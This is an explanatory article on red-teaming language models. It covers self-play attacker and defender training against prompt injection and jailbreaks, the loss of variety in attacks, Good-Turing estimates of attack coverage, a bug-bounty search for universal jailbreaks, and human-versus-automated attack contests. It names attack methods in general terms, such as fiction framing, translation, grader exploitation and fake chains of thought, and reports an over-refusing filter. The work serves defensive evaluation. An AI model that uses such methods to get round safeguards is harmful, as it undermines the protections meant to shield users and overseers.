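| Attacks that people wrote for the 2025 contest | Resisted all of them | Human attackers, but older attacks |
| Fake chains of thought | Resisted 95.9%, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1 | A type that OpenAI's own attackers had found |

The rise from 5.2% to 95.9% is the largest improvement, but it is weak evidence about unseen attacks. OpenAI collected the test attacks from one of its own trained attackers, and GPT-Red, which helped train GPT-5.6, uses the same type of attack. The rise mostly shows that a developer can nearly eliminate a serious known weakness. That is still important, since Meta's retraining in 2023 left about one in ten known attacks working.

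The first row is better evidence about transfer. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of some unusually strong attacks in areas kept out of training, so it learned something more general than the wording of its training attacks. But it may have failed on nearly half in the worst group. Wallace and colleagues warn that labelling and grading errors sometimes make a perfect score impossible, so the true failure rates may be somewhat lower.

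The gap between the first two rows comes partly from how OpenAI chose the attacks. The held-out tests include attacks that had already proved effective, while the figure below 4% averages over every attempt GPT-Red made, including its failures. MIT Technology Review also reports that more than 90% of some of GPT-Red's strongest attacks worked on GPT-5, and fewer than 23% worked on GPT-5.6. An attacker who can test ideas in private will keep the ones that work, so the results for strong attacks are probably a better guide to how well a model would resist a determined opponent.

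GPT-5.6 resisted every one of the contestants' attacks, which looks like the best result in the table, but this fixed set is an outdated test of the model. People wrote the attacks in 2025 against other models. If the same people attacked GPT-5.6 today, they would see their old attacks fail and try something else.

OpenAI also reports that GPT-5.6's ordinary abilities were unaffected and that its safety gains didn't come from refusing legitimate requests.

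### What later system cards report

In August 2026, OpenAI added prompt-injection results to the system card, its published report of safety tests, for GPT-5.6. The model has three versions, Sol, Terra and Luna. Sol failed on about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks. Indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time on Sol, 3.32% on Terra and 2.94% on Luna, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). Indirect attacks worked about 75 times as often on Sol as direct ones, and they are the greater danger for an agent because its user may never see the planted text.

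Resistance to jailbreaks showed no comparable gain. GPT-Red had trained less on them than on prompt injection, and less on long conversations and images than on single pieces of text. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for updated versions released in August, reports that Sol and Luna resisted jailbreaks about as well as recent predecessors when attackers adapted their strategy over several turns. OpenAI treats the results as provisional because it was still changing the test, but they fit the view that a defender improves mainly against the kinds of attack its attacker trained on.

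OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the next major model, released in September. OpenAI continued the GPT-Red approach, and resistance to indirect prompt injection rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. Resistance to direct attacks reached 99.99%, so that test can show almost no further improvement.

These percentages are averages per query, and attackers can query more than once. If every query had the same independent chance of success, an attacker who made 100 queries would have a 98% chance of getting through at least once at the earlier rate, and a 19% chance at Astra's. After 1,000 queries, the chance against Astra would be 88%. These are rough illustrations, since real chances depend on the scenario and the attacker's skill, but a persistent attacker could still succeed at a rate of 0.21% per query.

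Astra also resisted jailbreaks better than earlier models. One test used a fixed set of jailbreaks, half of them from an attacker that OpenAI hadn't used to produce training data. In a second test, the attackers held conversations with Astra and adapted to its replies. OpenAI says these attackers were quite different from the ones in training, and calls the improvement promising evidence that the protection generalises. Of OpenAI's published tests, the second comes closest to measuring transfer between types of attack.

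Nearly all of these figures come from OpenAI testing its own models, often with an attacker it had also built. Even if every figure is accurate, an attacker and defender developed together may share blind spots that these tests could miss. For Astra, OpenAI also ran evaluations with Gray Swan, which has no part in building the models. Jessica Ji, who studies AI security at Georgetown University, told MIT Technology Review that self-play was a good approach and that OpenAI's results looked "very promising", but she hadn't tested the model herself.

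Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find scenarios or whole classes of attack that GPT-Red misses. OpenAI sometimes gives GPT-Red an attack that a person invented and asks it for all the variations.

### Success up, variety down

Self-play is supposed to force the attacker to keep finding new attacks. Chris Tava of Microsoft tested whether it does in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), which aimed to reproduce, with smaller models, the loss of variety that his colleagues Bullwinkel and others had reported. The attacker was Qwen2.5-14B and the defender was Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model. Each round updated the attacker twice with GRPO, then updated the defender once, using direct preference optimisation to teach it to refuse the attacks that had worked. The attacker's reward depended only on whether its attacks succeeded.

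After each attacker update, Tava had it write eight attacks for each of 26 behaviours, which are harmful requests from a public collection that he kept out of training. He converted the attacks into embeddings and measured the average distance between attacks on the same behaviour, where distance is 1 minus cosine similarity. His measure, attack diversity retention, compares this with the untrained attacker:

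retention = total of the average distances now / total of the average distances before training

A retention of 1 means the attacks are as spread out as they were at the start. In one run, the average distance fell from 0.22 to 0.14, so retention was about 0.64. Before training, Tava decided to count variety as reduced only if retention and its whole 95% confidence interval were below 0.75 and the attacks still worked. All three runs met this standard after twelve rounds. The success rates below are the share of behaviours on which the attacker's first attempt worked against the original, untrained defender.

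| Run | Retention after 4 rounds | After 8 rounds | After 12 rounds | Success before training | Success after 12 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 4% | 85% |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0% | 58% |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0% | 77% |

Before the attacks narrowed, their variety rose well above its original level in two of the runs, to 1.41 and 1.66, while the attacker was still learning which attacks worked. A developer who checked only the first few updates would have concluded that training made the attacks more diverse.

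In an automated sorting of the successful attacks, requests framed as fiction or as a hypothetical case rose from 14% of successes in the first three updates to 63% in the last three. By the end, this family of attacks made up 79% of successes in the first run but only 32% in the third, where three other families also had sizeable shares. Retention was almost the same in both runs, so it is a poor guide to how many types of attack an attacker still uses.

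Some of the decline may come from length, because the attacks got longer during training and longer texts tend to have more similar embeddings. When Tava compared only attacks of similar length, retention after twelve rounds was 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72 in the three runs. Variety still fell, but the confidence intervals now extended above his threshold of 0.75. He also ended training after seeing interim results that were already below the threshold, so the intervals understate the uncertainty. All three runs used the same 26 behaviours, so their agreement is only weak evidence about other kinds of request.

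The experiment shows that a defender that keeps learning isn't enough to stop the attacker from narrowing its range of attacks. It can't show that training the two models together caused the narrowing, because Tava had no comparison in which the defender stayed fixed. Reinforcement learning that rewards only success tends to narrow an attacker even without joint training.

In every one of Tava's runs, the attacker succeeded far more often at the end of training than at the start, but with a narrower set of attacks. A high success rate therefore doesn't show that the attacks are varied. The narrowing agrees with what OpenAI saw when it used one defender, though Tava didn't test the remedy of using many. Wallace and colleagues base their claim that GPT-Red's attacks are very diverse on reading them, not on a measure like Tava's that tracks variety through training.

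## Measuring coverage and comparing people with machines

Tava could measure how far an attacker's range had shrunk by comparing it with the untrained attacker's. A developer who wants to know how many working attacks a search has missed has no such baseline, because nobody can list all the attacks that work on a model. Variety scores don't help much, since attacks with different subjects and wording can exploit the same weakness, as several of Hong and colleagues' attacks on Dolly did by leaving a sentence unfinished. Ecologists, however, have a way to estimate part of what a search has missed.

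### Estimating the chance of a new type

An ecologist who traps insects in a rainforest never catches every species. If many of the species in the traps have turned up only once, there are probably others that haven't turned up at all. If every species has turned up dozens of times, those traps probably have few left to catch. The statistician I. J. Good turned this into an estimate, which he credited to Alan Turing:

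chance that the next find is a new type ≈ types found exactly once / total number of finds

Suppose a red team's 200 successful attacks fall into 60 types, and 25 of those types occurred only once. The chance that the team's next successful attack will be of a new type is about 25/200, or 12.5%.

This works because a rare type is about n times as likely to appear exactly once in n successes as it is to be missing from all n and then appear in the next one. If the type accounts for a share p of the team's successes, the first chance is np(1 − p)^(n−1) and the second is p(1 − p)^n, and 1 − p is almost 1 when the type is rare. Adding up the first chance over all types and dividing by n gives the Good-Turing estimate.

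The estimate is slightly too high on average. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability*, simulated 25 reports of 20 equally common software defects. The estimated chance that the next report would reveal a new defect averaged 29.3%, while the true chance was 27.7%. For a developer deciding whether to release a product, overestimating this chance is safer than underestimating it.

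The 12.5% is a share of future successes, not of types. To estimate how many types are missing, ecologists also count the species they have seen exactly twice. If 10 of the red team's 60 types occurred twice, the usual formula, called Chao1, gives about 25² / (2 × 10), or 31, missing types. The team would then have found 60 of about 91 types, or two thirds. The missing types would make up only about 12.5% of its next successes because each one is rare.

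Böhme (2018) applied these estimates to software testing in *STADS*. He ran a fuzzer on a widely used library for reading image files. A fuzzer is a program that feeds another program huge numbers of altered inputs to try to make it fail. He counted each distinct path an input took through the library's code as a species.

| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs tried | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
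| Paths taken exactly once | 447 | 95 |
| Chance that the next input takes a new path | 1 in 142,000 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| Estimated share of paths found | 78% | 98% |

Continuing the fuzzing run was clearly worthwhile after 12 hours but hardly so after 24. Böhme let the fuzzer run for a week anyway, and it found 5,392 of an estimated 5,408 paths without ever crashing the library. Böhme argues that the chance of finding a new path is also an upper limit on the chance that the next input reveals a new vulnerability, so even a tester who has found no vulnerabilities can estimate that limit.

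### Where the estimate fails

Böhme's figures cover only the inputs that the same fuzzer could generate from the same starting files, and a red team's figures have the same restriction. Anthropic's crowdworkers in 2022 produced no role-play attacks, so role-play had almost no chance of being their next success. A low estimate from their data would have been correct for them but useless to Anthropic, whose own staff found that role-play worked. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas similarly note that a software defect that a fuzzer seldom hits may be one that users hit every day, so the same fraction means different things depending on who did the sampling.

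This estimate can be badly misleading when an attacker model has mode collapse. If the model has produced 10,000 successes of only three types, each of them many times, no type has occurred exactly once and the estimate is zero. The model finds nothing new because it keeps repeating those three types, and other types of successful attack may still exist.

An attacker that avoids repeating itself causes the opposite problem. If it never used the same type twice, every type would occur once, and the estimate would stay at 100% until the attacker ran out. The formula assumes that each success is an independent draw from the same source, which isn't true of people or trained attackers. Böhme's fuzzer also learned from its results, and he found that the estimates were still reasonably accurate. But one of his forecasts of how much of the library's code the fuzzer would reach missed a sudden jump.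 Ten minutes into the run, the forecast for fifteen minutes was 71.7%, and the true figure was 83.3%. A red team's coverage can jump in the same way when it discovers a new trick.

Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas warn that the method requires a count of how often people encountered each defect, rather than a list with one entry per defect. If a red team deletes duplicates before reporting, 60 types become 60 single occurrences, and the estimate becomes 100%.

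The estimate also depends on what counts as one type. If the team treats each new wording as a type, all 200 successes are different and the estimate is again 100%. If it sorts them into eight broad headings with several attacks under each, the estimate is zero. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) reports the same effect outside red teaming. Grouping short written items very finely by shared words put nearly every item in its own type, and the estimated chance of finding a new type stayed near 100%. Two red teams can therefore compare their estimates only if they use the same headings, preferably fixed before counting.

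Rarity is also less reassuring for attacks than for ordinary defects, because an attack that one tester in a thousand would think of can become common the day after somebody posts it online. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas observe that ten faults behind an obscure menu threaten fewer users than one on the sign-in screen, which is true when people come across faults by accident.

Despite these restrictions, the estimate can help the developer decide when a particular team should stop. At 12.5%, the team can expect a new type about once in every eight successes. If the figure falls to 1%, the developer would do better to hire different people or change the method than to keep paying the same team.

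### A long search that found no universal jailbreak

The Good-Turing estimate needs a number of successful attacks to work from. When a search finds almost none, the developer has to reason from the amount of effort put into the search instead. The best-documented example is a programme that Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe in *Constitutional Classifiers*.

Anthropic had fitted Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model now long outdated, with two filters, one for the user's messages and one that checked the reply as the model wrote it. Anthropic trained both on examples that language models had written from a list of permitted and forbidden subjects. The filters were meant to stop universal jailbreaks, each of which is a single approach that gets detailed answers to nearly every question in a dangerous field. Someone without scientific training would need reliable help with many steps to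 make a weapon, so a universal jailbreak matters much more than one lucky answer.

Anthropic recruited participants through HackerOne, a company that runs reward programmes for reporting security faults. It invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 took an active part. They had to get the system to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 per report. Anthropic told them how the system was built and, for most of the programme, let them resubmit a report after learning which answers had passed. Sharma and colleagues estimate from usage logs that participants spent 4,720 hours on the task (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). They calibrated this estimate on participants' self-reported hours, which may have been too high.

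Nobody found a universal jailbreak. An answer earned money if it contained at least half the detail that a model without safety training would give, and none of the 113 reports met that standard on all ten questions. Nine reports met it on more than six. When the researchers required full detail, no report succeeded on more than five questions, and the best participant succeeded on six questions across several reports.

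One report at first appeared to succeed on everything because a programming error had let participants see up to 128 more tokens after the filter flagged a reply. Sharma and colleagues fairly attribute this to how the system was deployed rather than to the filters, but such an error would help an attacker either way.

Suppose that people like these find universal jailbreaks at a steady average rate. If the rate were one per 1,600 hours, a search of 4,720 hours would still have about a 5% chance of finding none. That is roughly the fastest rate compatible with the result, and at that rate a second programme of the same size would find three on average. If 10,000 people each spent an hour searching, they would find about six. With the low estimate of 3,242 hours, the limit becomes one per 1,100 hours. The programme therefore gives good evidence that universal jailbreaks of this system were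 hard to find, but it doesn't show that none existed. It also provides little evidence about people with other skills or larger incentives. A participant who had reached half the detail had no financial reason to look for a better attack.

The partial successes may overstate what the attackers achieved. According to Sharma and colleagues, the best reports mostly exploited the automatic grader, either by rewording a question until it was nearly harmless or by eliciting very long answers that happened to include the expected terms. Success also depended heavily on the question, with only four reports getting through on the hardest and more than 30 on the easiest.

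The system also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's website, which was too much for a usable product. Anthropic later trained filters for chemical weapons content that raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points. In automated tests with attacks held out of training, the filters blocked more than 95% of attempts, compared with 14% without them. But the participants never attacked this version, so their 4,720 hours of testing are evidence only about the stricter one.

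### Contests between people and programs

GPT-Red beat human contestants on Gray Swan's scenarios, but the largest dataset on whether machines search for attacks better than people is older and harder to interpret. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people on 30 challenges, most of which involved getting a language model to reveal a secret string of characters. The challenges were on Crucible, a training site run by the researchers' own company, Dreadnode.

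When a person used a program to send attacks on a challenge, they solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% when a person typed every attack themselves. These figures do not compare people with machines, because a person wrote or set up every program. In more than half of the automated cases, the same person had also attacked by hand.

The automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and the manual ones 8.0, so much of the advantage may have come from persistence. Session length also affected the labels, since Mulla and colleagues began by classing sessions with ten or fewer messages as manual and those with more than 1,000 as automated. Someone who lost interest after three messages therefore counted as a manual failure. People who write a program are probably also more skilled and more determined than average. Mulla and colleagues acknowledge a related bias, that people automate mainly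 when a challenge is hard. They advise using human creativity to find a promising approach and a program to try its variations.

Two of their examples show why. In one automated session, the program failed 613 times before a slightly misspelled version of a forbidden request worked. Few people would have kept trying that long. On another challenge, a person succeeded on the twelfth attempt by presenting the request as a guessing game.

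*AIRTBench* (Dawson, Mulla and colleagues, 2025), a second study from the same company, tested twelve language models as attackers on 70 challenges from Crucible. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, solving 43 at least once in ten tries. The models took minutes where people took hours or days, and the researchers claim the models were more than 5,000 times as efficient on hard challenges.

That figure is almost certainly inflated. Mulla and colleagues measured human time from a person's first submission to the successful one, including all breaks, and the human times in the second study appear to have been measured the same way. The average for one challenge is 2,440 hours, or more than 100 days, which is too long to be continuous work. The models also failed at some challenges that people had solved. On one of these, 99 of 444 people succeeded and no model did. Models have become far more capable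 since early 2025, so this gap may have closed, but it shows that the two groups differed in which challenges they solved as well as in speed.

### Harms that nobody put on the list

Every challenge on Crucible has a goal that its designers chose. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, accepts that automation wins such contests but argues that the results can't show whether a developer still needs people. A benchmark fixes a threat model, the set of harms, attack types and situations that it tests. A program can search that set more thoroughly than a person can, but it won't find what the set leaves out. Gaikwad uses the term "threat-model coverage gap" for the difference between the people a benchmark was written for and the people who use the system.

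Gaikwad supports this with two historical examples of tests that were sound for what they covered. For about twenty years, academic cryptographers judged security systems by their mathematics. In 1993 Ross Anderson examined fraud against cash machines and found that nearly all of it came from faulty implementation and careless procedures. Researchers with other backgrounds later added attacks that timed a device or measured its electric current. In medicine, American rules kept women who could become pregnant out of most early drug trials from 1977 to 1993, so dosing data came mostly from men.

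Gaikwad also ran a small experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, translating 75 harmful requests from a standard English benchmark into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. None of the English requests drew an unsafe response, but 35 of the 375 translations did (9.3%). The difference is probably real, though a small automatic classifier judged the responses and no native speakers checked them. The statistical test also treats the five translations of each request as independent, which makes the evidence look somewhat stronger than it is.

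The experiment doesn't quite support the main argument. The harms all came from the English list, and software did the translating, attacking and judging. Once Gaikwad had thought of testing other languages, the rest could be done on a laptop in two hours. The experiment shows that an English benchmark misses failures, but not that only people from the affected countries could find them. Attacker models also aren't always confined to a fixed list. Perez and colleagues used Gopher to list groups that a chatbot might insult, and Beutel and colleagues used a model to generate thousands of attack goals. But a person still had to ask for these suggestions, and the models were trained largely on text that people had chosen to write.

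Gaikwad says the claim would be refuted if an automated attacker that started from an English-centred list found local harms as often as evaluators from the places concerned. The experiment did not include this comparison, so the question is open. In the meantime, Gaikwad proposes separate scores for how efficiently a method searches a stated threat model and how quickly it adds kinds of harm that nobody had listed. The Good-Turing estimate helps score only the first, because a harm that the judge doesn't recognise is never counted.

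Gaikwad says that user reports after release fill some of the gap, but points out that AI incident databases draw mainly on English-language news, so a developer in California is less likely to hear about a harm in Yoruba.

### When two success rates can be compared

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many comparisons of attack success rates are unsound. In their hypothetical example, a new jailbreak succeeds 65% of the time in a test and an old one 40%. Whether the new one is better in general depends on two conditions.

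The first condition, conceptual coherence, is that both rates must estimate the same kind of quantity. Two red-teaming studies fail this condition if one counts single attempts and the other counts a goal as achieved when any of many attempts works. Suppose that single attempts at 100 goals succeed 20% of the time against each of two models. If the same 20 goals always work against the first model and the rest never do, ten attempts per goal still give a success rate of 20%. If every goal works 20% of the time against the second model, ten attempts give 89%. The models look equally safe on single attempts, but the second is much more vulnerable to an attacker who keeps trying. In an experiment with 100 harmful requests, Chouldechova and colleagues found that changing the sampling temperature hardly altered the average success rate for single attempts, except at the highest settings, but greatly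 changed how the chances of success were spread across requests.

The second condition, measurement validity, is that the judge must detect what the researchers care about. A test that counted any response containing the word "hibiscus" as harmful would be perfectly precise but wouldn't measure harm. Ordinary errors can also distort a comparison. Suppose 50 of 1,000 attacks really work, and a judge catches 90% of these but also wrongly counts 10% of the failed attacks as successes. It will report 140 successes. If retraining cuts the real number to 10, the judge will report 108. The measured success rate falls by less than a quarter, even though the developer has stopped four fifths of the working attacks.

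Mulla and colleagues' comparison has good validity, because a program checked whether each person had obtained the secret string. Its coherence is poor, because it compares sessions of hundreds of attempts with sessions of eight. The programme at Anthropic had clear conditions but poor validity, because people could fool its grader. Gaikwad's note also makes a doubtful comparison, between the 9.3% rate and a 79% success rate that other researchers measured on GPT-4 in 2023. It suggests that later safety training may explain the difference, but the rates come from different models in different studies, so there could be many other reasons.

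Zhou, Wu and colleagues' *AutoRedTeamer* (2025) compares its program mainly with other programs and with prompts that people had written earlier. The program did not compete with human attackers, though Gaikwad cites the paper as a third case of machines beating people.

### How developers divide the work

Developers have mostly settled on using both people and machines. *Gemini* (2023), Google's report on its first Gemini models, described one common arrangement, in which the red team identifies a vulnerability and engineers then build automated tests that check for it repeatedly and at scale. OpenAI does something similar when it has GPT-Red generate variations of an attack that a person invented.

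By the time of *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google was using automated red teaming alongside its human red teams. It also paid a few outside groups, chosen for their knowledge of subjects such as cybersecurity, weapons and effects on society, to test an early version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. They had several weeks with the model and could turn its safety filters down or off. Google told them to design their methods independently of its internal tests. Some groups attacked by hand and described what they found, while others built automated tests and reported numbers.

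Letting outsiders choose the method partly answers Gaikwad's objection, since they may test for something Google had not considered. But Google chose the groups and assigned the subject areas. The groups also tested only the Pro models, not the cheaper Flash ones, and never saw the final version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. In 2026, OpenAI similarly combined its own trained attackers with evaluations by Gray Swan to test GPT-6 Astra.

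Professional red teamers were slower to trust automated tools. *Organization Matters* (2025) reports interviews with 15 red teamers, 11 of whom said they had high hopes for automated support but didn't rely on the tools available. One thought that recognising harmful content often requires human emotion. The interviews predate GPT-Red, and better tools may have changed some minds since. The red teamers also said they worked just before a product's release and had little contact with its users, who might have known of harms the team hadn't thought to test.
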